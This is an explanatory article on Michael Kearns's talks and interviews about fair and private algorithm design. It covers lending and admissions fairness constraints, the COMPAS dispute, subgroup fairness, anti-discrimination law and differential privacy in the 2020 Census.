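# Michael Kearns's interviews and talks on ethical algorithms

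## The book, the talks and the argument they share

Michael Kearns is a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn). He works on the theory of machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past data instead of following rules a person wrote. In November 2019 he and his Penn colleague Aaron Roth published *The Ethical Algorithm: The Science of Socially Aware Algorithm Design*, a book for general readers. An algorithm is a precise set of instructions for doing a well-defined task. Kearns and Roth call an algorithm ethical if its designers have written a precisely defined social norm, such as fairness or privacy, into it.

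Kearns came to the subject from the technical side. His University of Pennsylvania homepage lists years of quantitative trading on Wall Street, at Lehman Brothers, Bank of America, SAC Capital and Morgan Stanley, and he became an Amazon Scholar in June 2020. In Carnegie Council's *Designing an Ethical Algorithm, with Michael Kearns* (2019), he recalled that he and Roth began working on fairness about five years before the book; Roth had worked on privacy for much longer. Both had watched an obscure research field come to be used to decide who gets a loan, a college place or parole. Neural networks transformed speech recognition and image processing in the early 2010s, but the excitement gave way to what Kearns likes to call a "buzzkill" as reports accumulated of models that discriminated or leaked personal data.

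Kearns said at the Carnegie Council in November 2019 that other writers had already described those harms well for a lay audience, but that their books were "a little bit short on solutions". The books tended to end by asking for better laws, regulations and watchdog groups. Kearns and Roth agreed with those requests and added that engineers could also repair the algorithms themselves. Laws take a long time, whereas companies such as Google and Facebook could start at once and already knew how. Publicity for the book sometimes turned this into a claim that law had failed. Seattle24x7, announcing a joint event with Kearns and Roth, called the traditional fixes "woefully inadequate". Kearns was milder in the abstract of his Iowa State University lecture, *The Ethical Algorithm*, where he described calls for stronger laws as "standard and legitimate responses".

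In *Michael Kearns*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Kearns also said that he would not have attempted the book ten years earlier, because readers would first have needed another book to explain what algorithms and machine learning were. The book he and Roth wrote contains no equations. Roughly the first half covers privacy and fairness. Much of the second half covers apps whose bad effects arise from the combined behaviour of all their users, and the last part covers topics about which much less is known, such as interpretability and morality. In the Carnegie talk, Kearns showed a slide with the names of these norms in shades of grey, darker where the science was firmer. Privacy was the darkest, and he joked that the singularity was also on the slide, in a grey too light to see.

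### The appearances

Kearns explained the book many times, alone and with Roth. These are the main occasions:

- 6 November 2019: a talk with slides at the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs in New York, followed by questions from the audience. Kearns spoke alone.
- 19 November 2019: episode 50 of the podcast of Lex Fridman, an AI researcher who had worked on one of Kearns's trading projects as an undergraduate. This is a long one-to-one conversation.
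- 4 December 2019: a podcast interview for the Carnegie Council with Geoff Schaefer, who worked on AI at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton.
- 14 January 2020: Brookings' *The Ethical Algorithm* (2020), a public conversation in Washington between Kearns, Roth and the sociologist Nicol Turner Lee.
- Undated: Kearns's *The Ethical Algorithm*, a lecture in Microsoft Research's AI Distinguished Lecture Series, and a joint appearance with Roth in the Talks at Google series.

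Daniel Akst also interviewed Kearns over Zoom for the *Pennsylvania Gazette*, Penn's alumni magazine. The Brookings transcript almost certainly attributes an audience member's remark to Kearns. Near the end, the speaker describes having worked at a corporation that knew of an ethical problem and left it alone, then asks what regulators should do.

### How a lending model comes to exist

Kearns bases his case for ethical algorithms on the fact that lenders and others now build algorithms without writing the decision rules themselves, such as the rule for who gets a loan.

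Suppose a bank wants to automate its mortgage decisions. As Kearns described the process at the Carnegie Council, the bank starts with a file of people to whom it has lent before. For each person the file holds an *x*, which is everything the bank knows about them (the application form, and perhaps social-media activity that the bank bought elsewhere), and a *y*, which records whether they repaid. The bank then picks an objective function, the quantity that training is to make as small as possible. Almost always this is prediction error. Finally a training program searches an enormous family of candidate models, for instance neural networks of a certain size, each of which turns any *x* into a guess about *y*. With *n* past borrowers in the file, the program looks for the model *f* with the smallest value of

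error(*f*) = (number of borrowers for whom *f*(*x*) differs from *y*) / *n*

and the bank uses the model that comes out. The formula counts two quite different mistakes as equal: turning away someone who would have repaid, and lending to someone who defaults.

Kearns should have given more attention to the fact that the file covers only people who received loans. Nobody can know whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so before any optimising begins, earlier loan officers have chosen whom the model can learn from.

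The designer of such a system understands every stage of it but cannot say what the model will do with a given applicant without running it. In an ordinary program, the designer could point to the line of code that rejects people who have not been in their job long enough, but the model has no such line. The designer also has to test the model to answer a regulator's questions, such as whether it rejects creditworthy black applicants more often than creditworthy white ones, or whether publishing it would expose private information about the people in the training data.

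### The ethical hammer

Some people who heard the book's title thought it was a contradiction, because they saw an algorithm as a tool, like a hammer. If someone hits you on the hand with a hammer, the fault is theirs, and nobody would call the hammer unethical.

In his Carnegie talk, Kearns argued that algorithmic decisions have a moral character of their own, which cannot be attributed to the designer or the user. He gave two reasons. First, a learned model's misbehaviour is far removed from the person who oversaw its training, who did not intend it and could not have found it by reading the code. Second, an algorithm can serve many more purposes than a hammer, which does one thing that everybody understands, so its consequences are harder to foresee and blame is harder to assign.

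That conclusion is stronger than the argument for it, and Kearns did not hold to it consistently. A month later he told Schaefer that algorithms are human artifacts, that we are in control of them, and that "it's people who need to be responsible". Knowledge at Wharton, introducing an interview with both authors, reported them as saying that algorithms have no moral character at all. The two positions are perhaps compatible if the Carnegie remark was about intention. Roth said at Brookings that algorithmic discrimination typically involves no malicious engineer "hiding behind a curtain", only a reasonable-sounding objective and side effects that nobody anticipated. But an unintended harm can still be somebody's fault. If the bank can find out whether its model discriminates by running it on past cases, never checking is a decision for which the bank is responsible.

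Kearns's reply to Akst is better because it judges an algorithm by its outcomes, so it needs no theory of moral character. If a human lending office wrongly rejected black applicants at twice the rate of white ones, we would say that something in that office was producing racial discrimination, whatever its staff intended. We can say the same of a model. "Ethical" then describes what the algorithm does to people, and the comparison with a hammer is no longer relevant.

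### From a norm to a piece of code

If the trouble comes from an objective that includes only error, the obvious remedy is to add something else to it. Kearns explains how in nearly every appearance, using a four-step argument.

The argument begins with a definition of fairness. Philosophers, lawyers and economists thought about fairness long before computer scientists did, but they never had to define it precisely enough for a computer to apply. Kearns told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he learned how wide this gap was when he emailed a technical definition to his uncle, a moral philosopher, and asked what he thought. Kearns took the definition to be a variant of John Rawls's idea of fairness and expected a yes or a no, but his uncle replied that it depends. For a lending model, a usable definition has to specify at least which group to protect and what counts as harm to it. It might, for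 example, protect a racial minority from false rejection, measured by the false rejection rate, which is the share of qualified people in a group whom the model turns down. Kearns thinks writing such definitions is valuable even if nobody turns them into code, because it exposes flaws in intuitions that had seemed sound.

The designer then rewrites the training problem. Where the program used to look for the model with the smallest error, it now looks for

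the smallest error(*f*), subject to |FRR_A(*f*) − FRR_B(*f*)| ≤ γ

where FRR_A and FRR_B are the false rejection rates of the two groups, and γ is the largest gap that anyone is prepared to tolerate: zero, 1 percentage point, 5, or 25. Kearns calls γ a knob. At Brookings he stressed how small a change this is for the people who build such models, since they solve optimisation problems for a living. The constrained problem is harder to compute, but it belongs to the same field, and nobody has to go away and study for five years.

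Every model that satisfies the constraint was also available to the unconstrained search, so the best permitted model cannot have a lower error than the best model overall. If the most accurate model discriminates, removing the discrimination must raise the error. Kearns told Akst that this is a tautology, but it is one only for error as the bank has defined it and on the data the bank has. At Brookings, Roth allowed that people like him and Kearns may talk about trade-offs more than they should, because in practice the data are often so poor, or the target so badly chosen, that a company could improve accuracy and fairness together. Kearns answered that better data cost money too. He used Google as an example of the trade-off. If the company made sure that it did not show lucrative science and engineering job advertisements unequally by race, it would predict clicks less accurately and lose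 revenue.

Researchers can retrain a model at different levels of fairness and plot the error at each level, which produces a Pareto curve. Fridman asked whether it would one day be possible to call an algorithm 97 per cent ethical. Kearns said something like this is possible for one chosen definition of fairness. A lending model might earn that score if its false rejection rates for black and white applicants were within 3 per cent of each other. He then qualified this, saying the number means nothing until somebody has made the hard choices about whom to protect and from what.

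The last step is to choose a point on the curve, which Kearns leaves to policymakers. "This is where science has to stop and policy has to start," he said at the Carnegie Council. The right balance for predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend may not be right for job advertisements. He told Fridman that anyone who ignores the trade-off still picks a point, but without admitting it. He pointed out to Akst that a model built by deliberately ignoring the trade-off can be both less accurate and less fair than one chosen with the trade-off in mind.

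### What happens to the norms nobody mentions

The warning Kearns repeats most often in the talks is that "nobody should expect machine learning to ever give you something for free", as he put it on the Carnegie Council podcast. A training program searches a vast space of models for the one with the lowest error. It will select a model with a large racial disparity if that model's error is even infinitesimally lower, unless the designer has ruled that out. A fairness constraint likewise covers only the groups it specifies. If a bank equalises false rejections between black and white applicants but sets no constraint for men and women, the new model may treat women worse than the old one did.

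Read strictly, this warning means only that a model isn't guaranteed to respect a norm its designers left out. The model violates such a norm only where doing so reduces error, but nobody knows in advance where that is. Designers must still think of every group and every harm beforehand, which makes defining the norms much harder than the lending example suggests.

Someone in the Carnegie audience asked Kearns whether a system given a full list of constraints would still be useful. He replied that it might not be. More fairness may mean less accuracy or privacy, and more fairness of one kind may mean less of another. With enough demands at once, "you might not be able to do anything useful with data". He said the book's title should not be read as promising a master algorithm that satisfies every social norm and remains useful: "I don't think that thing exists."

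### Who should choose

Kearns consistently rejects some readers' interpretation of the title, that algorithms would work out for themselves what is fair, though his reasons vary. At Brookings he placed the choice of definitions "firmly in the human domain". With Fridman he was more provisional. He saw no value in involving algorithms in that choice now, because the subject was so emotionally loaded and there was so much about fairness that researchers did not understand even when they picked the definitions themselves, but he added "never say never". He was happy to let an algorithm search for the subgroup that a model treats worst, a task that uses a definition people have already supplied.

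Kearns does not want computer scientists to choose either, but he admits that they have been doing so. He calls the definitions in the research literature "received wisdom", meaning that somebody like him sits and thinks about what people ought to want. Another passage of the Fridman interview suggests why that is a problem. Kearns had moved between Wall Street and academia and noticed that each develops norms that seem natural to insiders but strange to everyone else. He thought abuses of power came more from this than from wicked individuals. He did not connect this point to machine learning, which is also a professional culture.

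Society must therefore make the choice, and this is the least developed part of the argument. Kearns names policymakers and regulators in one interview, political leaders and philosophers in another. He told Fridman that if society or the relevant stakeholders can agree, there is in many cases a way to encode what they agree on, but he offers no procedure for the cases where they cannot. When a questioner at the Carnegie Council asked how norms could apply across cultures that understand fairness and privacy differently, he said that little was known even about what ordinary people in one country think. In the spring of 2019, a small project at Penn had shown people pairs of criminal records and asked whether the two individuals were similar enough to count as equally likely to commit another violent crime. The team had not yet analysed the answers in detail, but the participants clearly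 disagreed with one another, and some held notions of fairness so strict that building them into a model would have made it much less accurate.

Turner Lee raised a related difficulty at Brookings. Kearns and Roth wanted regulators to hire more people with quantitative training. She asked how many people of colour were earning the degrees needed to compete for those jobs, because if few were, neither the designers of the algorithms nor their regulators would look like the people the algorithms are used to judge.

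## Fairness and what it costs

The limit on false rejections in Kearns's lending model is a form of group fairness, which requires some error rate to be about equal across groups. The "97% ethical" score he discussed on the Lex Fridman Podcast measures only the gap between the groups. A bank that wrongly rejects 1 per cent of qualified white applicants and 4 per cent of qualified black ones would score 97. A bank that wrongly rejects 40 and 43 per cent would get the same score, though it is much worse for applicants in both groups.

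Kearns also noted in the same conversation that the definition treats borrowers who get a loan they cannot repay as lucky, even though the loan may harm them. Similar definitions for criminal sentencing protect defendants but do not account for potential victims.

### One model for two groups

In his Carnegie talk, Kearns used college admissions to show how ordinary training can produce extreme discrimination. In his example, a college knows which of its past students succeeded, along with their school grades and their scores on the SAT, a standard American admissions test. Slightly under half of the majority group succeeded, and a diagonal line across a plot of grades against SAT scores separates them from the rest with few mistakes. The minority group is much smaller and slightly better qualified, since half of its students succeeded, and a line separates them from the rest perfectly. That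 line is lower because minority students have lower SAT scores whether or not they succeed. Kearns attributed this difference in scores to wealthier families paying for test preparation and repeat sittings.

As an invented example, suppose the college fits one line to 900 majority students and 60 minority students, and 30 of the minority students succeeded. The majority's line misjudges 10 majority students and all 30 successful minority students, which makes 40 mistakes in 960. Lowering the line far enough to admit those 30 might also admit 100 majority students who failed. A program that minimises mistakes therefore keeps the higher line, which is 96 per cent accurate but rejects every qualified minority applicant.

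The college can instead limit the gap in false rejection rates, which here is close to 100 points. As it lowers the limit, the line moves and the mistakes increase. On a Pareto curve with error on the horizontal axis and unfairness on the vertical, a steep stretch means a lot of fairness for few extra mistakes, and a flat one means that further fairness adds many mistakes. Kearns told Fridman that such curves might have to become the interface between researchers and the people who decide, for instance, how a parole system should work.

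If the college in the admissions example instead uses a separate line for each group, the mistakes fall to 10 and no qualified minority applicant loses a place. The trade-off arose only because the college used a single line for everyone.

### Two definitions that cannot both hold

Drawing a Pareto curve requires choosing a definition of fairness, and reasonable definitions can conflict. Kearns's example is the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the tool's scores in Broward County, Florida, and reported that it wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk about twice as often as white ones. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both races.

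Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), showed how both could be right. Let *p* be the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. Let PPV be the share of people labelled high-risk who do reoffend, and FNR, the miss rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to label. The false positive rate, meaning the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labels high-risk, is then

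FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

A tool might have a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. If the first group has a base rate of 0.5, 500 people reoffend and the tool correctly labels 400 of them. Since 80 per cent of its labels are right, it must have labelled 500 people in total, 100 of them wrongly. Those 100 are among the 500 people who did not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 20 per cent. If the second group has a base rate of 0.2, the tool correctly labels 160 of 200 reoffenders and wrongly labels 40 of the other 800 people, a false positive rate of 5 per cent. People who do not reoffend are therefore four times as likely to be labelled in the first group as in the second.

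The designer could raise the second group's false positive rate to 20 per cent, but the tool would then wrongly label 160 people in that group as high-risk while correctly labelling 160 reoffenders. A high-risk label would be right 80 per cent of the time in the first group and 50 per cent in the second. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for numerical scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2017). The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. A panel of human judges would face the same choice, because the arithmetic does not depend on a computer.

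### Fairness gerrymandering

Even with one agreed definition of fairness, the designer must decide which groups it covers. Kearns told Fridman that a model could be fair by race, gender, age and income separately and still discriminate against disabled Hispanic women over 55 who earn less than $50,000 a year. Kearns, Neel and colleagues named this problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) and gave a simple example. In a population split evenly by race and sex, a model approves every black man and every white woman and no one else. It approves half of each race and half of each sex, but rejects every black woman.

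Their remedy is to demand fairness for a huge collection of subgroups at once. For false positives, every subgroup *g* must satisfy

α(*g*) × β(*g*) ≤ γ

where β(*g*) is the gap between the subgroup's false positive rate and the overall rate, and α(*g*) is the share of the population who belong to the subgroup and whose true label is negative. With 18 yes-or-no attributes there are already more than 260,000 subgroups to check. Kearns and his co-authors proved that finding the worst-treated one is as hard as a learning problem that no known method solves efficiently in every case. In practice, standard learning methods often cope with such problems, so an auditor can use the same methods.

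The training algorithm is a game between two programs, a Learner and an Auditor. In each round, the Learner finds a model that balances error against unfairness to the subgroups identified so far. The Auditor then searches for the subgroup that the Learner's models, averaged over all rounds, treat worst. If the violation exceeds γ, the Learner adds a penalty for that subgroup. The result is a random mixture of the models from all the rounds.

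The first test used census, police and crime data on 1,994 American communities to predict which had high rates of violent crime. Always guessing "low" gives an error of about 0.30. The algorithm produced a range of models, from an error of 0.21 with no measured unfairness to an error of 0.12 with unfairness of 0.025. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) used the same data and cut unfairness from 0.026 to below 0.005, while error rose from 0.12 to 0.16. For a subgroup with an α of one tenth, that reduces a gap of 26 points in false positive rates to less than 5. They called such increases in error mild, although the model makes a third more mistakes.

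They also ran tests on data about law students, school pupils and adult incomes. On three of the four data sets, a method that equalised false positives for each attribute separately left much more subgroup unfairness than their own did. The exception was the law school data, where fairness by single attributes also produced subgroup fairness. On the income data, their algorithm had not converged after about 180,000 rounds. All these results come from the models' training data, so they do not show how well the fairness would carry over to new people.

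The 2026 survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* still cites this work as the reason to check combinations of attributes. It credits the follow-up with finding the problem in several families of fairness methods, but the 2018 experiments compared the algorithm with only one other.

The definition gives the least protection to small subgroups, such as the one in Kearns's own example, disabled Hispanic women over 55 on low incomes. It multiplies the gap by the size of the subgroup, so a limit of 0.005 allows a 50-point gap for a subgroup with an α of 1 per cent. Some discount of this kind is unavoidable, because nobody can measure error rates reliably for a handful of people.

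### What one rejected person gets

Most people probably want individual fairness, a promise about how each person is treated, and Kearns acknowledges that group fairness does not provide it. In getAbstract's *When You Talk to People About Fairness, the Conversation Immediately Becomes Political*, an undated interview from around the time of the 2020 census, he described a creditworthy black applicant whom the model turns down. He said it would be "cold comfort" to that applicant that the model wrongly rejects white people at the same rate. When the interviewer asked whether an algorithm could ever guarantee fairness "towards me", Kearns said no, except under assumptions that real data usually violate. Roth preferred "maybe" and estimated that usable technology was five to ten years away. In Penn Engineering's *The Science of Designing Ethical Algorithms* (2024), Kearns guessed that most people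 would find the group definitions "necessary, but not sufficient".

One form of individual fairness requires a model to treat similar people similarly, which raises the question of who counts as similar. In a Penn project that Kearns mentioned in his 2019 talks, researchers put that question to 43 undergraduates. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019) reports that each student saw 50 random pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data and said which pairs a model should treat equally. The students saw each defendant's age, sex, race and criminal history, but not whether the defendant reoffended. The researchers then trained a separate model for each student, in which the predicted risks for any pair the student chose could differ by at most a set amount, γ.

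The loss of accuracy varied widely between students. Error was 32 per cent without any constraint and 50 per cent at worst. Some students' choices allowed large gains in fairness for a slight rise in error. For others, no model did better than mixing the most accurate model with random guesses. Error was generally higher for students who chose more pairs, but even among those who chose about 16, it varied by nearly 8 percentage points. These undergraduates were not people whom COMPAS affects, and the paper warns against drawing policy conclusions from their answers.

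Later studies have refined the method. *Elicited Adaptation* (2026) recruited 30 black and 30 white respondents, each of whom judged 200 pairs of defendants from their own racial group. They said whether a given difference in risk scores was acceptable for two similar defendants, and their answers determined the tolerance, which the Penn researchers had chosen themselves. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) showed people the same 14 pairs of real defendants with race, sex or age either visible or hidden. It concluded that a measure of similarity should consider age and sex but ignore race.

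### Race as an input

Kearns thinks that ignoring race is often a mistake when building a model. At the Carnegie Council he called laws that forbid race as an input "a bad idea" and offered an alternative: "Use any data that you want. Don't racially discriminate." He argued that such laws can hurt the group they were meant to protect. In his admissions example, a college that may not look at race has to use one line for all applicants, and the best single line shuts that group out. He also argued that the ban no longer keeps race out of the model. It may have made sense for credit scoring in the 1970s, when lenders knew little about anyone, but a postcode is now a fairly good guide to race in the United States, and a model can combine it with many other clues.

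An audience member had asked the narrower question of whether a designer could use race in the fairness constraint but not in the model. Kearns did not really answer. It is technically possible, because the training program needs past applicants' race to compare error rates, but the finished model can decide on new applicants without knowing theirs. This approach is less flexible than two lines, but it applies the same rule to applicants of every race.

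The case for the bans is stronger than he allowed. People have an interest in not being judged by their race even when the average outcome improves. A ban on an input is also easy to state and to obey. Most importantly, a lender with permission to use race might use it against minorities. If black applicants default slightly more often than white applicants with the same income and history, perhaps because their families have less wealth to fall back on, a model that minimises error will mark them down for being black. This follows from Kearns's own warning about training programs. Letting lenders use race, as he proposes, is safe only if somebody also enforces the fairness limits he wants on the model's outputs.

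American law makes a similar distinction between disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of race, and disparate impact, which means using a neutral-looking rule that harms one group more without sufficient justification. The law on disparate treatment has moved away from Kearns's approach. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 already barred employers from setting different cut-off scores by race on employment tests, and in 2023 the Supreme Court ended race-conscious college admissions, so a college could not lawfully adopt his two lines.

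Enforcement of the disparate-impact doctrine has weakened as well. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed that November to remove the doctrine from its fair-lending rules, and in December the Justice Department dropped it from its rules for recipients of federal money. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court recognised it in housing law in 2015. In 2026 the doctrine therefore depends more on private plaintiffs and the states than on federal agencies. Kearns recommended in 2019 that the bans on using race as an input be repealed. Repealing them now would remove one protection while the federal government is reducing its enforcement of the other.

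### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Roth told getAbstract that trade-offs between fairness and accuracy are "inevitable". Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, tested for these trade-offs in four settings: mental health outreach to people recently released from jail in Kansas, housing inspections in San Jose, school dropout in El Salvador, and crowdfunding for American classrooms. In each, a programme could help only a limited number of people or projects, and a model ranked them by need. They measured accuracy as the share of those selected who had the need, and fairness as whether the model reached the same share of those in need in each group.

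The unadjusted models were far from fair. In Kansas, for example, the share of needy white people they reached was 40 to 100 per cent higher than the share of needy black people. The researchers then gave each group its own cut-off score, chosen to equalise these shares without changing the total number of people selected. Unlike Kearns and his co-authors, they set the cut-offs on past data and tested them on later data. The disparities largely disappeared, and accuracy changed by no more than 1 percentage point in any setting.

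This is consistent with the mathematics, which allows the loss of accuracy to be zero, and with Kearns's own data. In all four of the 2018 data sets, the most accurate model could become much fairer, as measured by single attributes, with little or no extra error. So "inevitable" is a misleading description of what most organisations would face when they first try to make a model fairer. Serious losses of accuracy tend to come later, when they demand almost perfect equality or protect many subgroups.

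Rodolfa and his colleagues gave reasons why their result might not hold everywhere. When a programme can help only a few people, those just above and just below the cut-off are about equally likely to need help, so exchanging some for others hardly affects accuracy. A programme with room for many more might lose more accuracy, as might one whose data predict need much better for some groups than for others. Their method also requires knowing each person's group when decisions are made, which in the Kansas case means knowing their race. And because the number of places is fixed at 500, giving one to a black person in need who would have missed out means that somebody else loses a place.

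The more recent *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025), by Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas, examines how easily companies could find fairer models of equal quality. It identifies mathematical and computational limits on the search but gives evidence that these limits are weak. If that evidence is right, a lender that has never looked for a fairer model will find it hard to argue that none exists.

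On the Carnegie Council podcast, Kearns used face recognition to answer the claim that the trade-off is false. If three-quarters of the training photographs show white people, a model that maximises overall accuracy will rely on the features that work best on white faces. The company can collect more photographs of black people or train a separate model for them, and either may remove the tension between accuracy and fairness, but both take money and development time. This is true, but it differs from his original claim, because a company that can make its model fair with a few weeks of work isn't choosing between a fair model and an accurate one. In the four public programmes, the adjustment required little more than reordering a list.

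### What the data leave out

All these measurements assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. Andrew Selbst and co-authors argued in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019) that fairness is a property of a whole social system, and that researchers go wrong when they define it for the model alone. A court's risk score may satisfy a definition of fairness while judges follow the score for some defendants and override it for others. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) made a related argument about COMPAS, that each side's definition served particular interests. Since the definitions cannot all hold at once, the paper suggested that it may be better to examine the broader process in which the court uses the scores.

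Kearns concedes much of this. He told Fridman that if police are racist in whom they stop and frisk, and the results go into the data, no clever method can undo it afterwards. He described his field as "looking where the light is". On the Carnegie Council podcast, he explained how the damage can grow. A model trained on arrests predicts more crime where police have made more arrests, the department sends more officers there, and they make more arrests. He said algorithms "cannot eradicate racism in society".

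The concession affects more of his argument than he acknowledged. In the COMPAS data, reoffending means a new arrest within two years. Suppose two defendants rated high-risk commit the same minor offence after release, and police arrest only the one who lives in a heavily patrolled neighbourhood. In the data, the prediction counts as correct for that defendant and as a mistake for the other. Both axes of the Pareto curve depend on such records, as do the base rates in Chouldechova's equation. A court could choose a point on the curve with equal measured error rates and still treat the more heavily policed group worse.

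## Personal data: privacy and personalised apps

The arrest records and loan histories that researchers need to test fairness are also personal data. Organisations usually anonymise such records before releasing them, by removing names and making other details less precise, for instance by giving a decade instead of an exact age. Kearns told the Carnegie Council in November 2019 that almost every technology company's privacy policy relied on some version of anonymisation, and that nobody could fix it: "It's a waste of time."

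### Why anonymisation fails

Kearns gives the example of a neighbour called Rebecca, a 55-year-old woman who may have been a patient at two local hospitals. Both hospitals have released anonymised records. In the first set, two records fit a woman of her age and area, one with HIV and one with colitis. In the second set, three records fit. HIV is the only diagnosis common to both sets of matches, so a neighbour who knows Rebecca's age and guesses where she was treated learns that she has HIV. Either hospital could have made its data less specific, so that a hundred records fitted her, but neither could know what the other would publish, or what anyone else might publish ten years later.

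On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Kearns cited Netflix, which in 2006 released about 100 million film ratings by 480,000 unnamed subscribers for a public contest. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (2008), Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov calculated that eight ratings with approximate dates would single out 99 per cent of the subscribers, even if two were wrong. They compared the Netflix file with public reviews by a few dozen Internet Movie Database users and found two people who were almost certainly in both.

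Careful anonymisation has a better record than these cases suggest. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues reviewed 14 known attacks in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (2011) and found that only two were on data anonymised to existing standards. Only one of the two used health data, and it identified 0.013 per cent of the people. Published attacks are a poor guide to secret ones, and Kearns is right that coarsening data can never guarantee that it will be safe from being combined with data that do not exist yet. But "a waste of time" is too strong a description of anonymisation at a hospital that also controls who may see the records.

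### What differential privacy promises

To find something better, Kearns started from the strongest promise he could think of, that no analysis using your data will ever harm you. He showed that keeping it would forbid useful research. Suppose that in 1950, when smokers had no reason to hide the habit, a smoker lets medical researchers use her record. Their study links smoking to lung cancer, and her insurer, which knows she smokes, raises her premium. The study has harmed her, so the promise would have ruled it out.

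Her own record made no difference, though. Any large enough collection of medical records would have revealed the link, and her premium would have gone up even if she had refused to take part. Differential privacy therefore compares the results of an analysis with and without one person's record. It permits harms that would have happened anyway and limits only what the person risks by being included.

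Let D be a data set, D′ the same data set with one record removed, M an analysis that involves some randomness, and S any set of possible results. The analysis is differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) in S]

and the same is true with D and D′ exchanged. The number ε (epsilon) is the dial between privacy and accuracy. At ε = 0.1, any result is at most 1.11 times as likely with the person's record as without it, and at ε = 1 at most 2.7 times. Someone who was 50 per cent sure that the smoker was in the study could become at most 52.5 per cent sure in the first case and 73 per cent sure in the second.

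Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients smoke, and the true number is 412. Removing one patient changes the count by at most 1. The hospital adds a random number *z* to the count, drawn from the Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, which has the density (ε/2) × e^(−ε|*z*|). The distances from any published figure to 412 and to 411 differ by at most 1, so the figure's probability density with and without the patient differs by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. The average size of the noise is 1/ε, so the published count is off by 10 people on average at ε = 0.1 and by 1 at ε = 1.

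An error of 10 hardly matters in a count of 412 but would make a count of 12 smokers in a village useless. The values of ε add up across questions, so a hospital that answers ten questions at ε = 0.1 has used a total ε of 1. Without that rule, somebody could ask the same question a thousand times and average out the noise.

Averaging also makes noisy data useful. In Kearns's account of an early use by Apple, each iPhone adds noise to its report of how long the owner spent in each app, and might turn 2.1 hours of reading the *Wall Street Journal* into 7.1. If each report is typically off by five hours and 100 million phones report, Apple's estimate of the average is off by about two seconds.

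### How settled the definition is

Kearns told both audiences that researchers had settled on differential privacy as the right definition of privacy, whereas fairness would always have several definitions. This is still reasonably accurate for most technical work. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) call differential privacy the de facto approach to provable privacy for language models.

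But people who agree on the definition of differential privacy can disagree about almost everything that determines how much privacy a person gets, and a company can satisfy the definition while promising its users very little. Kearns was clear that the definition does not set ε, which should depend on what is at stake. In *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017), Tang, Korolova and colleagues found that each item a computer sent had an ε of 1 or 2, but that the total could reach 16 a day and started again from zero every morning.

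The definition also permits something many people would call a breach of privacy. Kearns told Fridman about research that predicted people's sexual orientation, drug use and parents' divorce from their Facebook likes. A company could train such a model on other users' data with strict differential privacy, then apply it to your public likes. Your record made no difference to the model, so, as with the smoker's premium, the definition does not forbid the prediction. Kearns raised the research to show how much innocuous data can reveal, but it is also a reason to doubt that differential privacy covers everything people mean by privacy.

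Some researchers are working on alternatives to differential privacy. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) uses a definition based on how well an attacker could reconstruct the data from a result. Differential privacy has to hold for every possible data set, no matter what the attacker already knows, which makes it robust but often requires more noise.

### The 2020 Census

In 2019 Kearns called the coming US Census a "big moonshot test" for differential privacy. The Census Bureau must by law keep individual answers confidential, and he said every statistic it issued from the 2020 count would be differentially private. But the Bureau made some exceptions. It published exact state populations, which determine seats in Congress, and the exact number of housing units in each block.

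In June 2021, the Bureau set ε at 17.14 for data about people and 2.47 for data about housing in the tables that states use to draw electoral districts, after users had complained about trial releases with lower values. At 17.14, the formula allows a result to be about 28 million times as likely with a person's record as without it, which is almost no formal guarantee. But this figure describes the worst case, in which an attacker exploits all the tables together. The Bureau divided the total among many tables and levels of geography, and any one of them reveals far less.

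The noise was most visible in the smallest areas. Michael Wines reported in the *New York Times* in 2022 that the census showed 14 people living in a Chicago block that consisted entirely of a bend in the river. Data for larger areas were much more accurate. Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, in *Evaluating bias and noise induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's privacy protection methods* (2024), estimated that the published data were about as accurate as they would have been with swapping, the Bureau's earlier method of exchanging some households' records between places. The errors were generally no greater than those from other sources, such as missed households, but could be substantial where few people lived.

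Steven Ruggles, a demographer at the University of Minnesota, thinks the Bureau never needed the new method. In The Center Square's *Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues* (2026), he called the danger of re-identification under swapping "laughably exaggerated", though he also said the Bureau had added so little noise that the 2020 data were "virtually unaffected". The best reply to his claim about the danger is the Bureau's own attack on its 2010 tables. In *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (2023), Abowd and colleagues used 34 published tables to rebuild individual records, and showed that an attacker could verify a perfect reconstruction for blocks containing 97 million people. Within those blocks, they inferred race and ethnicity with 95 per cent accuracy for 3.4 million people who differed from most of their neighbours, so guessing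 from the make-up of the block would have failed.

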